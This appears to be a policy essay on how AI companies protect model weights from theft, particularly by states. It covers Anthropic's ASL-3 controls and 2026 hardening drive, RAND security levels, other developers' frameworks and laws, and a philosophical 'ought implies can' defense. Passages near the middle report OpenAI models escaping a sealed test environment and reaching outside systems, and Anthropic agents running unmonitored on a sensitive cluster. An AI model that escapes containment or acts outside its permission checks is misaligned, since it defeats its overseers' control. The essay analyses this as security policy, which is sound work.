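### What ASL-3 took

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard twenty months after first committing to ASL-3 protections. By then it had added more than 100 security controls, many of which followed practices already common at security-conscious companies. Anthropic was under less pressure while it had no model that needed these controls, so it might have moved faster if it had had one. Still, the time it took suggests that also reaching SL4 by May 2025 would have been very difficult.

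Several of the controls are designed so that a single mistake or stolen password is not enough to steal the weights. Under two-party authorization, for example, which Anthropic had planned in 2024, a second person must approve any temporary access to the weights. A thief who takes over one account still has to get past the second person, and the request leaves a record that monitors can check. This also hinders a state with a single agent inside the company, although the standard does not guarantee protection against such an attack.

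Anthropic also lets only approved software run on employees' computers. It wrote that this blocks "less sophisticated malware," which suggests it expected the control to work less well against a skilled intelligence service. It added reviews and required cryptographic signatures for code that affects the weights or security systems, to make it harder to slip in a malicious change unnoticed. It also planted decoys to reveal intruders and required its cloud partners to apply equivalent protections.

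The least conventional control is the limit on outgoing data. Weights often take up several terabytes, while a million English words of model output take up about six megabytes. Transferring two terabytes would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days if the company capped the connection at 10 megabits per second. A slower theft gives the company more time to notice unusual traffic and cut it off.

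In May 2025 Anthropic described these limits as preliminary. It expected eventually to set them low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had already taken over much of its network. That could make them unusually useful against states, because they can work even after an intruder gets in. But they have to cover every route by which data can leave, and they can't stop someone from carrying storage devices out of a building. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought a company could use them without much inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

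Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. When it activated the standard, the figure was 5.2%, near the bottom of that range, so it could have devoted almost twice as large a share of its staff to security without exceeding the range. Extra staff might have sped up much of the security work, though they could not have created hardware that did not exist.

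In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic again excluded targeted state operations from its ASL-3 protections. This time it explained that defending against attackers such as states with new zero-day attack chains "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." It did not repeat there its earlier reason, that these attackers would gain little, but it did not withdraw that reason either. The new explanation appears in an appendix on security controls, where a reader would expect a technical reason. Anthropic still said directly that it had not invested enough to stop these attackers, and it did not call stopping them impossible.

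### The hardening drive of 2026

Two months later, Anthropic made a much larger effort. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using many more AI agents internally. In early April it put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary.

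Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two or three months on this work, they contributed about 25 to 38 years of work, not counting the researchers or the lost product development.

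In return, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. These are substantial improvements, but RAND had placed reducing access at SL3, so Anthropic was still doing some SL3 work almost a year after it activated ASL-3.

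The drive shows that Anthropic can accept a large interruption for security when it considers the matter urgent. It also suggests how far off SL4 still was. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop nation-state attackers with new zero-day chains, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That statement describes the industry at present and doesn't show what one of these companies could do if it accepted a longer interruption.

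### Anthropic's security roadmap

Anthropic has also begun to work out what far stronger protection would involve. In February 2026 it set a goal, recorded in its *Previous goals*, of starting one to three experimental security projects by April. The candidates included a small research environment under extreme security, confidential computing throughout a model's development, and a system in which even staff would never handle the weights directly.

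By April 2, Anthropic had chosen two projects. One was a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protections. The first phase, due on May 15, would produce a list of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. The other project would let Anthropic verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would protect against someone secretly altering or replacing a model, but not against theft.

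On May 5, Anthropic postponed the first phase to the end of September because it wanted the staff for its broader hardening drive. It also reported that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This agrees with RAND's view of SL5, which also depends on such networks. But Anthropic had not yet completed the analysis, and it said the project should give it a better-founded opinion.

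The October update was more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It had begun using some of these controls and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future." But it had given physical security little attention because it prioritized other work, and the update included no figures for cost or productivity. Running some models in isolation would fall well short of SL5, which requires the same isolation for training and research, along with many other measures.

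The roadmap's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October, Anthropic added security for the underlying computing platform to the list, along with physical protection for data centers, because it was building its own. It also wrote in the roadmap that its models might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and in November it announced that it had reached its threshold for automated research. At least some of the planned improvements will therefore come after the models that most need them. Anthropic also warned that it could not guarantee how effective its security would be against future attackers.

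### Where the companies stand

Outsiders have to estimate where AI companies fall on RAND's scale, because the companies do not publish audited ratings and RAND did not design its levels as a compliance test. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, put leading developers at roughly SL3. These are individual judgments, but they agree that SL4 was not yet normal practice anywhere.

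The level of security needed to stop states may rise as the companies improve theirs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects defense to become harder for several reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are also improving faster than defenses. Stricter checks on customers and better protection against copying a model through its answers also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

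More capable models can also give weaker attackers skills that used to require a state. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. If criminals can get similar help, a company that wants to stop only criminals may need some of the defenses that RAND reserved for SL4. Covering states would then add less to the cost, because the company would have to pay for much of the protection anyway. Defenders also benefit from more capable models. Anthropic, for example, has used its own models to look for weaknesses in the environments that contain them.

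### Known intrusions and undetected theft

The publicly known security failures at AI companies range from careless publication to intrusions, and most did not involve model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to attacksurfaceai. In March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft blog post, in a data cache that anyone could reach through public links, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

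A more serious case came to light in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not take weights or customer data or enter the company's core networks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

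RAND counted two leaks of model weights, one of a language model from Meta in 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. It did not attribute either to a state. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. A government that can get enough of what it wants this way has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

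None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state. That is weak evidence that companies can keep states out, because a successful theft might well remain secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that wants to keep its advantage has no reason to announce the theft. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

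A short calculation shows how little silence can prove. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a particular model, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it by now if so. Both figures are invented. After hearing nothing, the person should lower the estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If the public would hear about half of such thefts, the estimate would fall to about 11%. The lack of reported thefts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that companies detect intrusions and disclose them.

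Anthropic's own monitoring has had gaps. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which AI agents ran without permission checks or monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake, and a spy would have taken care not to delete anything. Monitoring of AI agents is separate from the systems that watch for data leaving the network, so the incident doesn't show that a thief could have removed the weights unnoticed.

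Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, includes unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights in its definition of a critical safety incident. If governments required companies to report such incidents, they would learn about thefts that a company had detected and might otherwise have kept quiet about, but not about thefts the company had missed.

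## Where other developers and regulators draw the line

None of the main frameworks from other AI companies, and none of the main laws so far, clearly requires protection against states solely because a model could help people make biological weapons. This gives some support to the risk explanation, since lawmakers don't pay for the defenses and have less reason to spare companies the expense. That support is limited because most of these frameworks and laws name no particular class of attacker, and they are heavily based on one another.

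### Google: those who would gain could not steal

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives more detailed reasons than most. For each dangerous capability, Google recommends a minimum level of weight security for the whole industry. Its critical level for CBRN weapons covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. For these models it recommends "Security Level 2+," which adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to RAND's SL2. These may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, constant searches for intruders, and practice attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups.

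Google accepts that a theft or leak could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it argues that the people who would gain most from the model "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's third class of attackers (criminal syndicates and insiders).

Anthropic argued that states, the most capable thieves, would gain little from the weights. Google argues that the people who would gain from the weights could not steal them. In both arguments, few of those able to steal the weights would benefit from them. But Google's argument applies to criminal syndicates as well as states, so it can justify stopping below SL3, whereas Anthropic drew its line near the boundary between SL3 and SL4. This kind of argument can explain why a company leaves out states, but not how far below them it should stop.

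Google's argument, like Anthropic's, leaves out second-hand spread. Google mentions leaks but considers only whether the people who would benefit could themselves steal the weights.

Google doesn't mention the downsides of higher security in its reasoning about CBRN weapons, but it does for other capabilities. It writes that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors," yet it recommends the same Level 2+ because automated defenses and adaptation by society could limit the damage. Higher security and the resulting "costs to innovation" are therefore probably not warranted, in its view. Google thought states might want these weights but chose a level not meant to stop them after weighing the harm against the burden of more security, so neither risk analysis nor feasibility explains the decision by itself.

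Google doesn't mention cost in the CBRN case, which is some evidence that it thought the risk argument was enough there. The evidence is not strong, because a company with one good reason for a lower requirement doesn't need to give a second. Google also writes that its mitigations in general should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation."

Google's framework has no CBRN level for help to expert teams or state programs. A model that greatly helped a national weapons laboratory but gave poorer groups little help would not reach the critical level. No result from a test of biological ability can therefore bring states into the framework's scope.

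Google can also accept less security than it recommends, and gives the example of a model whose protections match or exceed those of other models with similar capabilities. It believes its recommended levels would have limited value unless the whole industry applied them. This is a sound risk argument, because a thief who can get an equivalent model from a less secure competitor gains little by stealing Google's. But if every company measured its security against its competitors', none would have to improve first.

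### OpenAI: all adversaries, but no standard of success

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a biological threshold much like Anthropic's. A model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic technical background in the field) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI describes the danger as more frequent "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors."

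OpenAI says its security practices are "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries," and it lists controls such as layered defenses, restricted access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. Read literally, "external adversaries" includes foreign intelligence services. But OpenAI doesn't say how likely its defenses must be to stop any given adversary, so a successful theft by a state would not show that OpenAI had broken its promise. Anthropic committed to less in its scope clause, but that commitment was easier to check.

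OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It lists encryption of the weights, approval by several people, limits on outgoing data and screening of staff. It discusses insider threats but names no class of outside attacker. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework for European purposes, so OpenAI may have named its expected attackers in the unpublished version.

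At a higher threshold, called "Critical," a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or could complete the engineering of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a serious commitment, similar to the one Anthropic withdrew in 2026. But OpenAI decides what the standard contains, and nothing in the framework prevents it from choosing one that doesn't cover attacks by states.

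An OpenAI model has since reached the Critical level, though for hacking rather than biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI took these steps after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. They show that OpenAI will interrupt important work for safety, but containing a model is a different problem from preventing a foreign government from stealing its weights.

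Like Google, OpenAI lets its level of protection depend partly on what other developers do. It allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Meta and xAI

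Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 appeals most openly to feasibility. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, which includes the spread of biological weapons, the company stops development and restricts access to a few experts. It also protects the model against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable." Meta names no attackers, so the difficulty and expense of the defense set the limit on its promise.

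Meta attached this practicability qualification to its highest risk category, but promised security against hacking and theft in the category below without it. A policy based only on risk would do the opposite, since the case for expensive security is strongest where the danger is greatest. One plausible reason is that only the most dangerous models would need defenses that Meta doubted it could build. Meta's wording can't reveal Anthropic's motives, but it shows that a large developer has explicitly limited its security promise to what is feasible.

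Meta's position was also unusual because it was known for releasing weights for anyone to download. Protection against theft matters only for models the company hasn't released.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, drew almost the same line as Anthropic. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it wrote that its security was sufficient to keep critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor." It gave no reason for stopping there. It also did not make the goal depend on what a model could do in biology or any other field. A limit that stays the same whatever the model can do is unlikely to come from an analysis of who would gain from a particular ability. xAI may have borrowed the line from other companies, or chosen the strongest claim it thought it could defend.

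### What regulators require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, completed in July 2025, comes closer than the state laws to naming a minimum class of attacker. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors." They must consider at least their models' current and expected capabilities. An earlier draft set the minimum at RAND's SL3.

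The non-state minimum gives the risk explanation some support, because the independent experts who led the drafting would not have to pay for the defenses. But the minimum applies to every model the EU considers a systemic risk, including one that is dangerous only because of its hacking ability, so the drafters did not base it on what a state would gain from a biological adviser. They may have wanted a minimum that every signatory could meet.

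The words "other expected threat actors" could also bring states into scope. The criterion is whether a state is likely to try to steal the weights, not how much harm it could do with them. In its June 2026 proposals for new laws, Anthropic called frontier model weights "high-value targets, including for sophisticated state actors." A company that holds this view would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect states to attack. The Code still leaves the developer to make the first judgment about which attackers to expect, and a developer may expect states to attack without being able to stop them.

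California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." The law does not require any particular level of protection. A company could comply with a standard that does not cover attacks by nation-states, as long as it described the standard accurately and followed it.

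New York's legislature came closer to naming strong attackers. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 called for protections that appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors." That phrase could cover either an intelligence service or a capable criminal group. Lawmakers then amended the act to follow California's approach much more closely.

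This evidence is weaker than it looks. California's lawmakers required companies to disclose their practices but did not specify which attackers to protect against. They did not conclude that protection against criminals was enough for a model that helps novices. They may have lacked the technical knowledge to set a level, or the votes to impose one, and the law does not show which.

Anthropic's proposals are more revealing because they describe what it would accept as a legal duty for every large developer. The company would require a security program "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise." Developers would also have to give a government agency detailed documentation on request, test their defenses regularly and report the types of weakness they find.

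Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gives as its reason for not following its own SL4 recommendation unilaterally. But Anthropic did not propose making SL4 or any other level a legal requirement. It may have thought a statute should state the principle and leave technical details to the agency. It may also have wanted to avoid a legal duty that no developer, including itself, could meet at the time. The phrase "scaled to the consequences of compromise" is a risk criterion, and an agency could use it to require protection against state attackers if a theft would do enough damage.

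| Body and date | What triggers the requirement | Attackers named | Stated reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Non-state groups, most employees, untargeted state campaigns | Excluded attackers would gain little |
| Google, April 2026 | Help to low to medium resourced actors, with severe expected harm | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Those who gain most probably can't steal the weights |
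| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices | "External and internal adversaries" | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, including one with biological weapons | None | Technical feasibility and commercial practicability |
| xAI, August 2025 | No biological trigger | A "motivated non-state actor" | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Any model with systemic risk | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Expected attackers and model capabilities |
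| California's SB 53, 2025 | Unreleased weights of large developers | "Internal or external parties" | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Models covered by the act | "Sophisticated actors" | None |
| Anthropic's legal proposals, June 2026 | Models covered by the proposed law | External and insider threats | Consequences of a theft |

### Advice from outside the companies

RAND's 2024 study does not recommend a security level for any particular model. Greenblatt is sympathetic to the view that theft matters little at CBRN-3, which supports the explanation that risk analysis set the limit for biology. He is more worried about AI research, which counts against using the same limit for both thresholds.

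*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two former US security officials ask for much more. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." She considered that well below what it takes to resist a country like China. She wanted the companies to isolate their systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, and she wanted the US government to provide classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

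The feasibility explanation predicts that people who would not bear the cost of protection will ask for more of it, as they do here. But Rosen and Neuberger were talking about the most advanced models of December 2026 and about national security in general. Officials may want to keep such models from China because they are useful for hacking, military planning or AI research, even if the models add nothing to a Chinese weapons program. Their statements therefore don't show that a model with only CBRN-3 abilities needs protection against states.

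The security ratings in the same report may be more useful. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Without that access, RAND could have missed both secret defenses and weaknesses.

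If the ratings are about right, the companies' promises fairly closely match what they can do. Anthropic promised protection against non-state attackers, and its security is roughly at the level designed to stop them. OpenAI wrote "external and internal adversaries" without a limit, but was apparently no better protected. This fits the feasibility explanation well. But companies also build the defenses they have promised, so the limit may have determined the level of security rather than the reverse.

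### How much the agreement is worth

The companies did not reach their conclusions independently. METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI acknowledges that it adopted a reporting practice that parallels Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track. Google cites documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR as part of the discussion that informed its framework.

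They also share RAND's scale. Google defines its security levels by RAND's, Anthropic consulted RAND researchers, and the EU's drafters used SL3 before settling on more general wording. Anyone who chooses a level from this scale adopts its grouping of attackers by how hard they are to stop, even if they choose the level for reasons of risk.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much copying matters. Suppose a body is twice as likely to choose a non-state limit when states gain little as when they gain a lot. If the odds that states gain little start out even, five bodies choosing that limit independently would raise them to 32 to 1 (2⁵), or about 97%. If four of the five copied the first, the odds would be only 2 to 1, or about 67%. The real situation is somewhere in between, because the companies did some analysis of their own.

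Even if the developers didn't copy each other, they might agree because they face the same obstacles. They buy similar chips, several of them rent space from the same cloud providers, and they recruit from the same small group of security specialists. If one of them can't stop a foreign intelligence service at an acceptable cost, the others probably can't either. Both explanations therefore predict roughly the agreement seen among developers. Agreement among regulators would be better evidence, but the EU's drafters consulted developers extensively, and the American laws don't specify a class of attacker.

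The treatment of employees is more informative because the companies differ. Google's Level 2+ includes measures against insiders, such as checks on staff with sensitive access. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded the threat from employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The EU Code also covers insider threats and makes no exception for staff with access. Google and the EU included a group that Anthropic left out, although all three were concerned with models that could do severe harm.

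Google is much older and larger, and its existing security infrastructure probably makes protection against insiders cheaper. If so, the difference reflects how hard the defense is for each company. However, Google recommends measures that "address" insider risk, which is looser than promising that insiders will probably fail. It also judges that its ordinary background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. Some of the apparent difference may therefore be in the wording.

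### Protection against states for biology alone

Anthropic comes closest to asking for protection against states because of biological ability alone. It recommends that the industry apply roughly SL4 to models that help expert-backed teams. Google has no equivalent biological threshold. OpenAI would halt development of a model at its Critical level, but it has not said which attackers its security would then have to stop. The EU Code might require a developer to consider states, but only if they are expected attackers.

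Google recommends SL4 for one capability, fully automating the work of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. It says the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole," and accepts that it may slow innovation considerably. Google reasons that anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly develop far more powerful ones. States are among the few actors with that much computing power, so in this case the actors able to steal the weights would also gain the most from them.

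The difficulty of SL4 did not stop Google from recommending it where it thought the danger great enough, even though no leading developer was known to have reached that level. Its lower recommendation of Level 2+ for models that help poorly resourced groups make CBRN weapons therefore probably reflects a judgment that stronger security would bring too little benefit. Anthropic's industry recommendations follow the same pattern. However, both companies could recommend SL4 for future models at little immediate expense, while a stricter biological standard could have applied to models they already had or would soon release.

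## Whether "ought implies can" justifies the exclusion

Suppose feasibility did set the line, and Anthropic left states out because it could not stop them at a price it would accept. The company might still have done nothing wrong, since it seems unfair to blame anyone for failing to do what they could not do. Philosophers call this idea "ought implies can." It gives a short defense of the exclusion:

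1. No one is obliged to do what they cannot do.
2. No AI developer can stop a determined state from stealing its model weights.
3. So no AI developer is obliged to stop a determined state from stealing them.

This defense is a reconstruction, since no leading developer appears to have used the phrase "ought implies can" to justify its security limits. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy and wrote that some of the stronger safeguards in the old one "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action." It added that it had never expected to achieve all of them alone and had hoped governments would be helping by the time the safeguards were needed. That is roughly the second step. But Anthropic concluded only that it should change its own promises, and it still recommended that the industry as a whole protect against states.

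### Where the principle comes from

Philosophers usually trace the principle to Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagined a prince who orders a man to give false evidence against an honorable person and threatens to hang him if he refuses. Kant thought the man might not know whether he would refuse, but must admit that he could, because he recognizes that he ought to.

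Kant inferred here that a man can do something from the fact that he ought to, while the developer's defense is that it has no duty to do what it can't. The two inferences are logically equivalent, but Kant used his to take away an excuse. He also had a demanding view of what people can do, and thought a man could refuse even if he would be hanged for it. By that standard, a company can do many things that would make it fall behind in a race.

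Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against the principle in *"Ought" Conversationally Implies "Can"* (1984). In his example, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a movie instead, at a theater 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer keep his promise. If inability removed the duty, people could escape their promises by making themselves unable to keep them. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that "ought" merely suggests "can" in some conversations. Advising someone to do the impossible is pointless, so listeners assume that the speaker thinks the advice can be followed. But when people assign blame, they may still say that Adams ought to meet Brown.

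Peter Vranas defended the principle that "ought" implies "can" in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007). He argued that an obligation corresponds to a reason for action, and that people have reasons to do only what they have the ability and the opportunity to do. On this view, people who make themselves unable to meet an obligation no longer have it, but others can still blame them for causing that inability.

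The first step of the defense is therefore reasonable but open to dispute. It is most plausible when "cannot" means, as it did for Vranas, that someone lacks the ability or the opportunity to do something. Someone who could do it but finds it too expensive has both the ability and the opportunity.

### What developers cannot do

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguished hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones, such as a society's economy, institutions and culture. Hard constraints rule a proposal out, while soft constraints make it less likely to succeed. People can often change soft constraints over time, so feasibility under them comes in degrees.

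Most of the obstacles to stopping states are soft. Some of the equipment hasn't been built yet, and the work takes years, disrupts research and needs help from governments. But a soft constraint can be as binding as a hard one when the deadline is close. A company can't install a device that will take another three years to develop, whatever it pays. So whether the second step is true depends on what "stop" means and on the deadline. The table covers May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and uses RAND's estimates.

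| What the duty might require | Could Anthropic have done it by May 2025? | Would "ought implies can" remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that no state ever succeeds | No, at any price | Yes |
| Reach SL5, against top-priority state operations | Almost certainly not | Yes, for that date |
| Reach SL4, against standard state operations | Very doubtful | Only if it really was out of reach |
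| Make theft slower and more expensive for states | Yes, to some extent | No |
| Delay the model, delete it or never train it | Yes | No |

The defense works for the first two rows, but few people would have asked for a guarantee. Anthropic also excluded standard state operations, not only top-priority ones. It had promised in 2023 to do what the fourth row describes, and it dropped that goal a year later.

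The argument may therefore use "cannot" in two senses. The first step is convincing if the word means "impossible", but the second is true of SL4 mainly if it means "possible only with unacceptable sacrifice", so one of the steps becomes doubtful if the meaning stays the same. "No one is obliged to do what demands too much" may also be a good principle, but anyone who uses it has to say how much is too much, and that depends on how dangerous a theft would be.

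Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also treated feasibility as depending on which agent is to bring about the outcome. One company may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service when several companies and a government together could. In that case, the company's inability does not excuse the group. Each member may still have a duty to help bring about the necessary cooperation, for instance by supporting a law that binds everyone. Gilabert has elsewhere called duties to expand what one is able to do "dynamic duties."

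### The option of not building

The defense also assumes that the duty is to secure the weights. The duty might be better stated as a requirement either to secure dangerous weights or not to have them. A company that can't secure them can still choose not to have them, so its inability does not release it from the duty.

English law has treated some dangerous things in this way since *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1860s case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The judge Colin Blackburn held that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril." Reasonable care was no defense. If the mill owner could not be sure of keeping the water in, he could have decided not to build a reservoir. Later courts narrowed the rule considerably and have been reluctant to blame an owner for an escape deliberately caused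 by a stranger, such as a thief. The case still shows that the law can attach a duty to the decision to create a danger.

Anthropic's policy once had this structure. Until February 2026, the company promised to pause training, withdraw a model or delete its weights if it could not protect them to the required standard. The scope clause excluded state attackers from that promise at ASL-3.

A developer may not know what a model can do before training it, so "do not build" is harder to follow than it sounds. But a company that discovers a dangerous ability afterward can still delete the weights or store them offline. It can also wait before training the next model, as Anthropic recently did. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the chief executive's announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment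 and security than Anthropic then had. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. One of the delay's two main purposes was to improve the security of the weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

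This delay protects against espionage better than the pause on general releases does, because a state can't steal a model that doesn't exist. Some press reports confused the two. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release.

It is hard to tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A skeptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose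 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors were not alarmed.

Six weeks is also far less time than SL4 would probably take. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei did not name the attackers that the better security should stop. The episode therefore shows that a leading developer can refrain from building, at least for a while, but not that Anthropic could have waited until it was able to stop states.

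Amodei accepts this in principle. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop." He evidently thinks Anthropic can stop but, for now, should not. This is a judgment about what would be best, and "ought implies can" has no bearing on it.

### Inability of a company's own making

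Adams could not meet Brown because Adams had gone to the movies. A developer's inability may also result partly from its own earlier choices. A company that starts a four-year security program one year before it needs the result will not finish in time, but it might have if it had started earlier or trained its models later.

Anthropic predicted in 2023 that ASL-4 security would take years of planning, but it began its first projects on extreme security only in the spring of 2026. In the meantime it kept training stronger models, which meant it would need the protection sooner.

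Sinnott-Armstrong would say a company in this position still ought to stop states. Vranas would say it no longer has that obligation, but others may blame it for how it lost the ability. Either way, "we can't do it now" is an incomplete excuse unless the company explains what it did while it still could have stopped them.

The comparison with Adams is too harsh in some respects. Adams went to the movies for his own amusement, while Anthropic spent the time on other safety work as well as on its business. Anthropic could not have built some of the hardware alone, and it did not control how fast its competitors moved. But the pressure from competitors is only partly external. Each leading company cites the others' speed as a reason for its own, and so adds to the pressure that the others use as an excuse.

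### An excuse is not a finding about risk

Even if all these objections fail and no developer has a duty to stop states, that would not support the reason Anthropic gave in the scope clause. That reason is a prediction about how much states would gain from the weights, and its truth doesn't depend on what developers owe other people.

A doctor who can't cure a disease has no duty to cure it, but the patient is no less ill. If the doctor wrote "not seriously ill" on the chart because no treatment existed, people relying on the chart would make bad decisions, such as not looking for a specialist. A government that relies on Anthropic's published reason is in the same position as those people.

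So even a sound version of the defense could justify leaving states out of the standard, but it couldn't support the reason Anthropic published for doing so. That reason may still be true and sincere, but it needs its own evidence from tests of what the models can do.

### Karnofsky on pausing alone

The best reply to the argument about not building is that not building would make the world more dangerous. Karnofsky makes this reply in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. The pause would then change who builds the most capable models without slowing anyone else down.

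The reply is especially strong for theft. If Anthropic gave up its position, a foreign intelligence service could steal a similar model from a rival instead, so giving it up would achieve very little.

Some critics answer that a pause would alert the public and governments. Karnofsky thinks this unlikely because of what he calls the "grey zone," the long period when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet show that they are dangerous. More than nine months after applying ASL-3, and after work that included a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky worries that a company that paused in this period might seem to be crying wolf, which would make a later warning less credible. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He does not rule out a future pause by one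 company, but he opposes promising one before anyone knows what the evidence and the politics will be.

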